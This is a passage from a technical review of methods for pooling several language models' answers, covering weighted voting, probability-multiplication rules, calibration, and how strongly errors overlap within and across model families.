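Ai and colleagues prove that if the models are independent and none does worse than guessing, the right answer's expected advantage is at least as large under Inverse Surprising Popularity as under a plain vote. The difference shrinks roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of options. Estimating the probabilities from M questions adds an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√M, so the method needs a large batch of questions that every model has answered.

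The new rule can raise the right answer's expected advantage without raising accuracy. In the 90%, 60% and 60% pool, it raises that advantage from 0.60 to 0.68. But the models' agreement rates are 58%, 55% and 55%, so any two of them still outvote the third. Every decision is therefore the same as in a plain vote, and accuracy stays at 79.2%. With two options and only three or four models, the simplified rule can settle ties but can never overturn an outright majority.

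Ai and colleagues simulated four independent models, with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, answering 10,000 questions. With two options per question, the plain vote scored 85.1%, the best member 90.3%, Inverse Surprising Popularity 90.5%, and Optimal Weight, using the true accuracies, 91.4%. With ten options, the models rarely chose the same wrong answer, so even the plain vote reached 95.5%. Inverse Surprising Popularity scored 96.5% and Optimal Weight 96.8%.

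### Results with real models

After some exclusions, the tests on real data used 56,380 cases from UltraFeedback, 109,820 from MMLU and 11,785 from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that phones pregnant women and new mothers with health messages. In the UltraFeedback test, models chose the better of two responses. In the ARMMAN test, they predicted whether a woman would listen to the next message for at least ten seconds. The main pool consisted of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

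| Test | Plain vote | Dawid–Skene | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

OW-L and OW-I scored the same in this pool. They beat the plain vote by 0.5 to 1.5 points. They also beat the best member by about half a point on two of the tests, but scored below GPT-4o on MMLU. Ai and colleagues object that nobody can identify the best member without labelled questions, but a small labelled sample may be enough to identify it.

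They also tried all 16 pools that take one model, either strong or weak, from each of the four families. Over the three tests, OW-L beat the plain vote in 47 of 48 cases, and each of the other two methods did so in 46. However, on MMLU, none of the methods matched GPT-4o's solo score in any of the eight pools that included it.

The largest gain over a plain vote was 14.2 points, when OW-L scored 84.3% on ARMMAN with a pool of Phi-4 and three weak models. OW-L got the same score in all four pools that contained Phi-4 and GPT-3.5, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them, so it was probably giving one model's answers throughout. If so, it succeeded by finding the best model without labels, and the other models contributed nothing to the final answers.

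OW-I scored 68.5% with the same pool, below the plain vote's 70.1%. Its provisional key rarely differs from the majority answer, and the majority was weak here. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem in tests that use one model's answers as the key for grading others. Models gain marks for sharing the key's mistakes and lose marks for being right where the key is wrong.

Adding weaker models also exposed errors in the weights. When Ai and colleagues combined all eight models instead of only the four strong ones, OW-L's accuracy fell on all three tests, for example from 90.4% to 88.5% on MMLU. The best possible rule would not have lost accuracy, because it could have ignored the weaker models. Inaccurate estimates, overlapping errors or both must therefore have distorted the weights.

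Shared mistakes remained the hardest cases. On 13,886 MMLU questions, at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option. The plain vote scored 17.2% on these questions, Inverse Surprising Popularity 18.7% and Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies 24.8%. Weighting recovered some right answers from outvoted models, but even Optimal Weight failed on about three questions in four.

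In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested Inverse Surprising Popularity with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It beat the plain vote on all six tests, by 1.5 points on average. It also beat the best member on five tests and tied it on the sixth, a commonsense test where the plain vote scored 2.3 points below that model.

### Weights that allow for shared errors

Optimal Weight can count the same evidence twice. Suppose a pool contains a model with 80% accuracy and two identical copies of a model with 70% accuracy. The copies each get a weight of 0.85, so together they outvote the better model, which has a weight of 1.39, and the pool scores 70%. The copies should share a single weight of 0.85, since the second vote adds no information. The better model would then decide the answer, and the pool would score 80%.

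Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, develop rules that allow for overlap. They criticise Ai and colleagues for assuming independence, and for relying on agreement statistics that take many questions to estimate and may change when the type of question changes. Their simpler rule still gives each model one weight, but estimates it together with the overlap between models. Their fuller rule also has a term for each pair:

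log-odds of "yes" = constant + sum of aᵢ over the "yes" voters + sum of bᵢⱼ over pairs of "yes" voters

A negative b makes two "yes" votes count for less together than they would separately. With six models, there are 15 pairs. An extension of Dawid and Skene's procedure estimates all of these numbers without labels.

Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that ignoring overlap can cause errors that adding more models cannot remove, even if each model is better than chance. In their example, the models lean moderately towards "no" when the true label is "no". When it is "yes", they agree almost unanimously, usually on "yes" but sometimes on "no". A near-unanimous "no" is therefore evidence for "yes", and a rule that accounts for this pattern will use it that way, but a rule that assumes independence will count it as overwhelming evidence for "no". The example proves that such cases are possible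 but doesn't show that they are common.

They also tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, as judges on three yes-or-no tasks.

| Task | Plain vote | Weights assuming independence | Weights adjusted for overlap | Weights plus pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
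| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Allowing for overlap improved results more than weighting by accuracy alone did on every task. The comparison covers only voting rules, so it doesn't show whether any of them beat the best judge. The estimates also used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled examples per task.

The pair terms may be less useful for multiple-choice questions. "Toxic" means the same thing in every example, so the pattern of agreement between models can differ between toxic and harmless comments. "Option A" has no fixed meaning once the options are shuffled, so it cannot have its own pattern of agreement. The adjusted weights would still apply, because two models that repeat each other's mistakes do so whatever the order of the options.

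## The case for multiplying probabilities

A vote records each model's answer but not its confidence. A model that puts 51% on an answer counts the same as one that puts 99% on it. Weighting votes by past accuracy doesn't fix this, because a model's weight is the same on every question but its confidence varies. Supporters of pooling therefore want to combine the models' probabilities on each question.

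Suppose three independent models answer yes-or-no questions. Each has good evidence on a random half of the questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and weak evidence on the other half, where it is right 60% of the time. Each is therefore right 75% of the time overall, so a weighted vote gives them equal weights and scores 84.4%, the same as a plain vote. If each model also reports its chance of being right on each question (90% or 60%), multiplying the probabilities raises the score to 88.4%. The whole gain comes from questions where one confident model disagrees with two unsure ones.

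### Linear, log-linear and product pools

Statisticians worked on combining experts' probabilities long before language models existed, and Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the early work. Three rules matter here:

- The linear pool averages the probabilities, using weights that add up to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace.
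- The log-linear pool, also called the geometric pool, raises each probability to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to sum to one. The weights again add up to 1, so two equally weighted models each get the power ½, a square root.
- The product rule multiplies the probabilities at full strength, as if every weight were 1, and then rescales them. Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, derived a rule of this kind from axioms. Dietrich (2008), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, derived one for groups whose members each have private information.

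Usage varies, and Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, count the geometric pool as a kind of multiplicative pooling.

Suppose three models give option A probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and B is the only other option. Two of the three rank A higher, so a majority vote returns A. The product for A is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.030, and the product for B is 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.182. After rescaling, A has 14% and B has 86%, so the product rule returns B. With equal weights, the linear and log-linear pools also return B, but less confidently, giving A 40% and 35% respectively.

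An equally weighted log-linear pool always chooses the same option as the product rule, because taking the same root of every product doesn't change which one is largest. The two rules differ only in how much confidence they give that option. The linear pool can choose differently. If two models give A 75% and a third gives it 1%, the linear pool gives A 50.3%, while the product rule gives it 8.3%. The product rule multiplies the odds, and the third model's odds of 99 to 1 against A outweigh the other two models' combined odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If any model gives an option a probability of zero, the product for that option is zero whatever the other models give it, so Dietrich and List define the log-linear and multiplicative pools only for probabilities above zero.

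The best weighted vote for independent models is a special case of the product rule. Suppose a model always gives its chosen answer a probability equal to its overall accuracy, p, and splits the rest evenly over the other K − 1 options. Its chosen answer then has (K − 1) × p / (1 − p) times the probability of each other option, and the logarithm of that ratio is the model's weight in Ai and colleagues' Optimal Weight method. When the model's confidence varies, the product rule in effect gives it a different weight on each question.

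### Shared and private evidence

Dietrich and List argue that the choice of combining rule depends on whether the models share their evidence or each have their own. Suppose two models start at 50% on each of two options, and a document favours option A by 4 to 1. A model that has read the document should give A 80%.

| Who has read the document | Correct result | Linear pool | Log-linear pool | Product rule |
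|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| One model | 80% | 65% | 67% | 80% |

If both models have read the same document, the product rule counts it twice. If only one has read it, the product rule gives the correct result, because multiplying by the other model's 50% for each option changes nothing. The other two rules would pull the combined probability toward the uninformed model's 50%.

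Dietrich and List prove general versions of both results. A log-linear pool gives the same result whether every member learns a piece of news before pooling or the group learns it afterwards. A multiplicative pool gives the same result even if only one member learns the news before pooling, and no other kind of pool has this property. They defend the linear pool as a fair compromise between people but not as a way of combining evidence. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, describe restrictive conditions under which the log-linear pool matches a full Bayesian calculation.

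The pools also treat unanimity differently. If every expert on a climate panel gives an event a 90% probability, the linear and log-linear pools return 90%. But Dietrich and List argue that the group's probability should be higher if the experts all started from a much lower probability and each reached 90% through separate evidence.

Language models can have both kinds of evidence. Kostka and Chudziak, in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, describe three agents judging a therapy. One reads current trial registers, one relies on training data from two years ago, and one has a database of drug interactions. They object that averaging treats the agents' disagreement as noise, when it comes from differences in what the agents can know. All three would still share whatever they had learned from the same medical texts.

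### Deriving the product rule

Let y be a possible answer, and let d₁ and d₂ be everything that two models have learned. Each model's posterior is P(y | d₁) or P(y | d₂), and the aim is to find the pooled posterior, P(y | d₁, d₂). By Bayes' rule,

P(y | d₁, d₂) ∝ P(y) × P(d₁, d₂ | y)

where ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results need rescaling to sum to one. P(y) is the prior, the probability of the answer before either model's evidence.

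The first assumption is that the two bodies of evidence are independent once the answer is fixed:

P(d₁, d₂ | y) = P(d₁ | y) × P(d₂ | y)

Applying Bayes' rule to each model separately gives P(d₁ | y) ∝ P(y | d₁) / P(y), and the same for d₂. Substituting both into the first formula gives

P(y | d₁, d₂) ∝ P(y | d₁) × P(y | d₂) / P(y)

With M models, the product contains M posteriors and the divisor is P(y) to the power M − 1. The second assumption is a uniform prior, in which every answer is equally likely beforehand. Dividing by the prior then scales every answer's score by the same factor, so the rule reduces to the product of the posteriors.

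The formula no longer contains the evidence. Dietrich emphasises that a group can therefore use all its members' information without anyone having to describe it. This is convenient for language models, which cannot list everything they learned in training.

The first assumption allows the models' answers to be related. Two jurors who notice different signs of guilt will tend to agree, because the same guilty defendant produced both signs. Dietrich therefore assumes independence only after fixing whether the defendant is guilty. Likewise, language models can agree because an answer is correct without violating the assumption, but agreement caused by reading the same misleading web page does violate it.

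### Correcting for the prior

Suppose the prior probability of an answer is 0.8, and two models each give it a probability of 0.8. Neither model's evidence changes the probability, so the pooled posterior should also be 0.8. The uncorrected product rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gives 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. Dividing by the prior odds of 4 to 1 brings the odds back to 4 to 1, or 0.8.

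Dietrich works out the correct group probability for many combinations of prior and posteriors. The table shows the results when two members both report 75%.

| Prior probability | Correct group probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 25% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% |

If both members report 75%, each must have had strong evidence for the answer if the prior was 10%, but evidence against it if the prior was 90%. A rule that uses only the posteriors gives the same result in every row, so it can't be right in all of them. Dietrich therefore asks each member to report a prior as well.

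Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice test makes each letter equally likely to be right, but some answers are still more plausible than others. If five models lean towards Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania just because it is large and historic, like the people in Prelec and colleagues' study, multiplying their posteriors counts that knowledge five times. To correct for this, one would divide by the probability each answer would have based on this common knowledge alone, but there is no obvious way to get that number from a language model.

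### When some models share evidence

Suppose one model gives option A a probability of 0.8 and a second gives it 0.3, with B as the only other option. Their odds for A are 4 to 1 and 3 to 7. Multiplying these gives odds of 12 to 7, a probability of 0.63, so the combined answer is A. Adding an exact copy of the second model changes the odds to 36 to 49, a probability of 0.42, and the answer becomes B even though the copy adds no new evidence.

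Equal averaging makes the same mistake, lowering A's probability from 55% to 47%. But the product rule becomes much more confident as copies are added. With ten copies of the second model in the pool, averaging gives A a probability of 35%, while the product rule gives it less than 0.1%.

Copies are an extreme case of what Dietrich calls subgroup information, which is evidence that two or more members have but others lack. In an example based on one of Dietrich's, one juror hears only witness A, another hears only witness B, and a third hears both. If each witness's report favours guilt by 3 to 1 and the prior is even, the jurors' probabilities of guilt are 75%, 75% and 90%. The two reports together justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but the product rule counts each report twice and gives 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

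Dietrich also gives an exact correction. If the first and third jurors can state the odds that their shared report supports on its own, and the second and third can do the same for theirs, the group divides its combined odds by both numbers, which turns 81 into 81 / (3 × 3) = 9. In general, every subgroup with evidence of its own must report a probability based only on that evidence. Five members can form 31 subgroups, and the calculation grows faster than exponentially with the size of the group. It is hard to see how Qwen and Llama could report what follows from only the training data they share.

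Lowering the weights is a simpler correction. Raising the probabilities from the second model and its copy to the power ½ restores the original 0.63. But one weight per model can only correct for average overlap, and overlap may differ by subject. Dietrich quotes Genest and Zidek as finding no definite guidance on how to choose such weights or what they mean.

The objection is old. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* criticised an earlier multiplicative rule for giving a decision maker no way to allow for dependence on the expert's assessment. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* developed a model that allows for dependence and is reasonably easy to use when the quantities are normally distributed.

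### The argument from Blackwell's theorem

In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang and colleagues give a more general argument for pooling, based on a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. It uses three ideas:

- An information structure is a set of possible signals, together with the probability of each signal under each possible truth. A medical test that comes out positive for 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones is an example.
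- The value of an information structure is the expected payoff to someone who sees the signal and then takes the best available action.
- A garbling is a new signal made from an old one without looking at the truth again. It may discard detail, add random noise or both. A clerk who copies test results and sometimes misreads them produces a garbling of the test.

Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is a garbling of another exactly when no ideal decision maker would do better with the first signal than with the second, whatever decision they face. In the opening example, reducing each model's 90% or 60% to a "yes" or "no" is a garbling, and it lowered the score from 88.4% to 84.4%.

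Zhang and colleagues treat each model's training data as its private signal. The models' votes depend only on that data, the question and the random draws that produce each answer, so the result of a vote is a garbling of all the private data together. The same is true of debate, however long it lasts, because the first messages depend only on the agents' private data, and each later message depends on one agent's data and the messages before it.

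No vote or debate can therefore beat an ideal decision maker who has all the private evidence and chooses the answer with the highest pooled posterior. For debate, this assumes that the agents don't gather new evidence as they argue, for example by searching the web.

This conclusion does not show that the product rule beats debate, because the product rule's result is also a garbling of the models' private evidence. Blackwell's theorem ranks two garblings only if one is a garbling of the other. If each model votes for its most probable answer, the votes are a garbling of the posteriors, so the best use of the posteriors does at least as well as the best use of the votes. The product rule makes the best use of the posteriors only when its assumptions hold. Debate can pass on facts and arguments that the posteriors leave out, so the theorem does not rank it against the product rule.

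The product rule gives the pooled posterior when the models' evidence is independent given the answer, the prior is uniform, and the models' posteriors are exact. No vote or debate can then beat it. Zhang and colleagues describe independence as an idealised reference point, not a fact about modern models, and say that the product becomes overconfident as the models' training data overlap more. They conclude that the product rule should work best with a few agents whose knowledge is as close to independent as possible.

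The theorem is also less informative about questions that depend on reasoning. A mathematics problem usually contains all the evidence needed to solve it, so an ideal reasoner would already be certain of the answer. The upper limit is then 100%. Models fall short of it because they make mistakes in their working, which a debate may help them correct.

### How MA-PoP estimates the probabilities

To use the product rule, one first needs each model's posterior. Zhang and colleagues' method, MA-PoP, estimates it for multiple-choice questions in five steps:

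1. Each model answers the question five times at temperature 1.
2. A separate entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, scores how strongly each response supports each option.
3. A small calibration network turns the scores for each response into probabilities.
4. The program averages the five sets of probabilities from each model to estimate that model's posterior.
5. It multiplies the models' posteriors, rescales them and returns the most probable option.

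The method averages a model's samples because they all draw on the same training. Multiplying the probabilities from five samples would count the same evidence five times. In tests with copies of a single model, accuracy improved as the number of samples rose from one to five, then levelled off.

An alternative is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens A, B, C and D. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons against this. Some options are whole sentences, and multiplying the probabilities of their tokens makes the result depend on their length. Even with single letters, the model may be about to start a sentence instead of naming an option. In their example, it puts 90% on "The" and 1% on each of the four letters. Rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 100% gives 25% each, which gives no information about the answer. Asking for a letter alone would probably reduce the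 second problem, but it would prevent the model from reasoning before it answers.

The calibration network needs questions with known answers. The appendix lists 245 of them across six tests: 14 on formal logic, 31 on professional medicine and 50 from each of the other four. The network treats all options alike, so changing their order only changes the order of its outputs.

The paper describes a single network for all the tests, with option scores as its only inputs. If the same network also serves every model, it cannot take into account which model wrote a response. On a set of medical entrance questions, Mistral 7B alone scored 31% and Falcon-H1 7B alone scored 58%, but responses from the two with the same option scores would get the same probability. The product rule would then give the weaker model less influence only if its answers were less consistent or less clear.

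MA-PoP takes little more computation than voting on the same responses. On the medical entrance questions, five models used 4,862 tokens per question with MA-PoP and 4,853 with a repeated-sample vote, while the debates used between 6,386 and 23,095. The whole procedure took about 25 seconds per question, of which scoring the responses took less than one.

### Which parts of the method help

MA-PoP scored higher than every voting and debate method in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. They removed or replaced parts of MA-PoP to find out why. The pool consisted of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Falcon-H1 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

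| Test | Best member, one answer | Best model's calibrated posterior only | Product without calibration | Product with simpler calibration | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 80.2% | 82.4% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| Formal logic | 58.7% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 63.5% | 73.7% |
| Sentence completion | 82.7% | 82.3% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Common sense | 83.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 88.0% |
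| Preferred response | 55.7% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 55.7% | 59.0% |
| Medical entrance | 57.7% | 59.3% | 61.0% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Average | 69.7% | 71.6% | 72.4% | 72.2% | 76.3% |

Temperature scaling, the simpler calibration, which adjusts all the scores with one learned number, did no better on average than no calibration. Removing the calibration network lowered performance by 3.8 points on average, and using only the best model's posterior lowered it by 4.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pooling contributes more than calibration and that the two work best together.

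These results support combining several models more clearly than they support multiplying their probabilities, because the version without pooling drops the other four models as well as the multiplication. A better test of the product rule would compare the product of the same five calibrated posteriors with their average. The average, or linear pool, might recover much of the 4.6 points, since it also uses evidence from all five models.

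Some of the gain also doesn't come from combining different models. With five copies of Qwen2.5 7B, MA-PoP reduces to that model's own estimated posterior, so there is nothing to multiply. It still scored 64.3% on formal logic, compared with 54.0% for a plain vote. The 512-token limit on responses may be one reason. A response cut off at the limit may have no final answer to count in a vote, but the entailment model can still score its reasoning. The test has only 126 questions, so the gap is about 13 answers.

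### How well calibrated the posteriors are

When probabilities are multiplied, one overconfident model can make the pool choose the wrong answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model puts 80% on A, while a second puts 95% on B but is right only 60% of the time when it is that sure. The product rule chooses B with 83%. If the second model's probability were corrected to 60%, the rule would choose A with 73%. *Combining Expert Judgments*, an earlier paper on experts, also requires calibration in proving that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own and rescale.

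Zhang and colleagues measured calibration on the medical entrance questions by grouping answers with similar stated probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group.

| Model | Average gap before calibration | Average gap after | Largest gap before | Largest gap after |
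|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27.4 points | 8.7 | 51.1 | 12.8 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 23.1 | 5.6 | 39.9 | 29.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 10.7 | 43.9 | 27.8 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 19.7 | 3.1 | 36.8 | 24.3 |

The network removed most of the average error, but three of the four models each still had a group of answers whose stated probability was off by at least 24 points. These errors matter because the product rule combines them across models.

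The figures describe each model separately. Even perfectly calibrated models can produce an overconfident product if their evidence overlaps, as the jurors' does in the witness example. Zhang and colleagues say that overlap lowers performance gradually instead of causing a collapse, and they cite their results with copies of one model. Those results cannot test the claim, because MA-PoP uses a single posterior for all the copies. Multiplying identical posteriors would have changed only the confidence in the chosen answer, not the choice itself. Accuracy is harder to maintain when only some of the models overlap, as in the pool with posteriors of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3.

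### Tasks that break independence by a known amount

In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) avoid uncertainty about training data by giving each agent its evidence in the prompt. They know exactly how that evidence relates to the right answer, so they can calculate how much information even perfect probability reports would lose. The agents were copies of Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.5 9B or a small Gemma 4 model.

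Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. A correct answer given with certainty has a log loss of 0, and one given a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.693. The reporting loss is the lowest expected log loss achievable from the agents' exact probabilities, minus the lowest achievable from all the underlying evidence. If the reporting loss is zero, the probabilities contain everything needed for the decision.

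In the first task, three agents judge whether a machine is faulty. Each sees a private instrument that is right 70% of the time, and all three see the same inspection report. The instruments' errors are independent, so the reporting loss is zero. Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault, but all three instruments indicate that the machine is working. Each agent then gives a fault a 56% probability. The product rule counts the inspection three times and returns 68%, but the correct probability is 19%. Dividing the product rule's odds twice by the odds from the inspection alone gives the correct result.

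Chu and Shen made this correction by asking a model for one more forecast based only on the inspection. With either Qwen model, the corrected product recovered the exact pooled posterior in all 32 cases, for a log loss of 0.440. The linear pool scored 0.514 and the uncorrected product 0.560, so multiplying without the correction was worse than averaging. When the inspection carried no information, the corrected and uncorrected products both scored 0.482. Gemma made some errors in its probabilities, but the corrected product was still the best of its three pools.

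The second task, judging whether a delivered connector matches the order, violates the independence assumption. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. The two types are equally common, so each agent gives a match a 50% probability whatever it sees. The ordered and delivered types are independent overall, but once we know whether they match, either one reveals the other. Multiplying the agents' probabilities and normalizing still gives 50%, while the agents could determine the answer by telling each other the connector types.

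A fuller version added capacity and temperature requirements. The corrected product rule was right in 44 of 60 cases with all three models, compared with 60 of 60 when a program sent the relevant facts to a final model. The Qwen models had reported exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came entirely from reducing the evidence to probabilities. When the agents took turns choosing facts to send, the smaller Qwen model was right in 50 cases and the larger in 53. Exchanging facts therefore beat even the corrected product rule, although the agents sometimes left out a necessary fact.

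In a third task, Chu and Shen varied the amount of dependence. Two agents each saw a noisy sensor and one digit of a two-digit binary code. Whether the digits matched was a further clue to the machine's state. One digit alone revealed nothing, so neither agent's probability could reflect this clue. Across nine settings, the calculated reporting loss ranged from zero to 0.693. With Qwen3.5 27B, the observed difference between pooling and reading all the facts was within 0.020 of the calculated loss in every setting.

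Pooling can win despite losing information, as the smaller Qwen model's results show. When it had to read all the facts, the model gave 19 invalid answers in 288 cases, and Chu and Shen assigned each one a heavy penalty of 13.8. With those penalties included, pooling had the lower loss in six of the nine settings. A numerical rule avoids the risk of misreading a message, so it may be safer when the model that reads the evidence is unreliable.

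A fourth task tested what the agents should send instead of probabilities. One agent had an error code, and the other had a manual listing a yes-or-no decision for each of 16 or 64 codes. Every probability report was 50%, so the corrected product rule was right about as often as chance, in 52 of 100 cases. With 64 tokens for messages, sending as many manual entries as would fit gave 74 correct answers. Having the agent with the manual ask for the code first gave 100 correct answers with both Qwen models, but used over twice as many tokens in total.

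Asking first was unnecessary when a compact encoding let the whole manual fit in one message. Even with the complete table of 1,024 entries, Qwen3.5 27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly, though it answered all 25 when it had more room to reason. Gemma often failed to send the code at all, and scored slightly lower when it was supposed to ask first (35 of 50) than when it was not (37 of 50).

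An ordinary question can have the same structure as the connector task. Suppose the question is whether two scientists were born in the same country, and one model has only the first scientist's birthplace while the other has only the second's. Both models might put 50% on "yes", and multiplying their posteriors would leave it at 50%. If the models exchanged birthplaces, either could answer. Debate is better suited to such questions, and multiplication to ones where each model has separate evidence about the whole answer.

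## Do different model families make different mistakes?

Every argument for mixing model families depends on the families making different mistakes. Voting or multiplying probabilities can outweigh an error that one model makes alone, but neither helps much when most of the pool makes the same error. Models' errors overlap heavily, even when different companies trained them. The overlap is usually smaller between families than within a family, but the difference is often small, and much smaller than the variation among individual pairs of models.

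### What counts as a shared mistake

Two models can miss the same question but give different wrong answers, and this can change the result of a vote. Suppose five models answer a ten-option question and two are right. If the other three choose three different options, the right answer wins with two votes. If all three choose the same option, the right answer loses three to two.

Overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree mostly on questions they both get right. Two models that each score 90% must agree on at least 80% of the questions, even if they never miss the same one. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions they both missed.

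The published answers came from two leaderboards, which rank models by test score. One, run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, covers open models, including many that individuals had adapted from a developer's original. The other, Stanford's Helm, also covers proprietary models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The lower rows of the table come from a regression that separates the effects of developer, architecture and accuracy.

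| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if each chose a wrong option at random | 13% | 33% |
| Average models, different developer (and architecture, on Hugging Face) | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Effect of sharing a developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of sharing a base architecture | +7.6 points | no data |
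| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

Helm's questions have four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which explains the lower rate there. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by chance.

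These results give only modest support to mixing families. On Hugging Face, an average pair of models with different developers and different architectures still chose the same wrong answer about three times as often as expected by chance. On Helm, the accuracy of the two models mattered much more than whether they shared a developer.

Even models with nothing in common can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and one attracts 70% of all wrong answers while the other two attract 15% each. When two such models are both wrong, they would pick the same option 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose among the wrong options at random. Some of the overlap may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share, but it hurts a vote either way.

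Models from different developers can also make nearly identical mistakes. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, so combining them would add almost no variety. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two. The figure was lower, at 97%, for two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model.

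### Why more accurate models overlap more

Kim and colleagues did not test why more accurate models' errors overlap more, but part of the reason could be that better models guess less. Suppose that when two models both miss a four-option question, they either each guess at random among the wrong options or both pick the same tempting one. If they guess on three-quarters of these questions, they agree on 0.25 + 0.75 / 3 = 50% of them. If better models guess on only two-fifths, agreement rises to 0.6 + 0.4 / 3 = 73%, without either model learning from the other.

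The questions that accurate models still miss are also unusual. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the ten hardest of the 305 multiple-choice questions include two about a government resolution that the prompt did not contain and one about a court ruling that probably came after the models' training. On two more, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to prefer a concrete answer. Another question was faulty, with an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Problems like these affect every family and make up a larger share of a model's errors as it gets better at ordinary questions.

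Training may also be making the models more alike. Kim and colleagues cite research that found similar internal representations in different models, meaning that the numbers inside one model can be translated into those inside another. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and some also train on other models' output.

Two strong models can have a higher overlap than two weak ones and still share fewer mistakes in total. Suppose two weak models both miss 20 questions out of 100 and give the same wrong answer on half of them. They share 10 mistakes. Two strong models that both miss only 5 questions and give the same wrong answer on 73% of those share fewer than 4. The strong pair is still the better choice, but a second strong model leaves a larger fraction of the first one's mistakes uncorrected.

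The Colombian study suggests that the pattern continues in newer models. Its fifteen models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their wrong choices overlapped 87% of the time, well above the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. If 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models picked at random would agree only about 77% of the time. The overlap was still large enough that the fifteen-model vote got about 19 fewer answers right than Gemini alone.

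The same study grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups reflected ability rather than developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the analysis also counted agreement on right answers, so the strongest models would have formed a group even if their mistakes were unrelated. The grouping is therefore weak evidence that family makes no difference to errors.

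### How much a different family is worth

A formula separates the effect of accuracy from the effect of overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply it to models that judge whether claims are true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

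p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both fail on 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% of false claims. The 0.04 is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the overlap to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 17% instead reduces it to 8.0%, so in this example a three-point improvement in both models' accuracy helps slightly more than the reduction in correlation.

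Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities for 15 open-weight models from five families on five sets of claims. To compare families, they trained probes, simple classifiers that tell true claims from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it reads each claim. They tried a mass-mean probe, which compares those numbers with their averages for true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which fits a logistic regression to them.

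| Probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both wrong, same family | Both wrong, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

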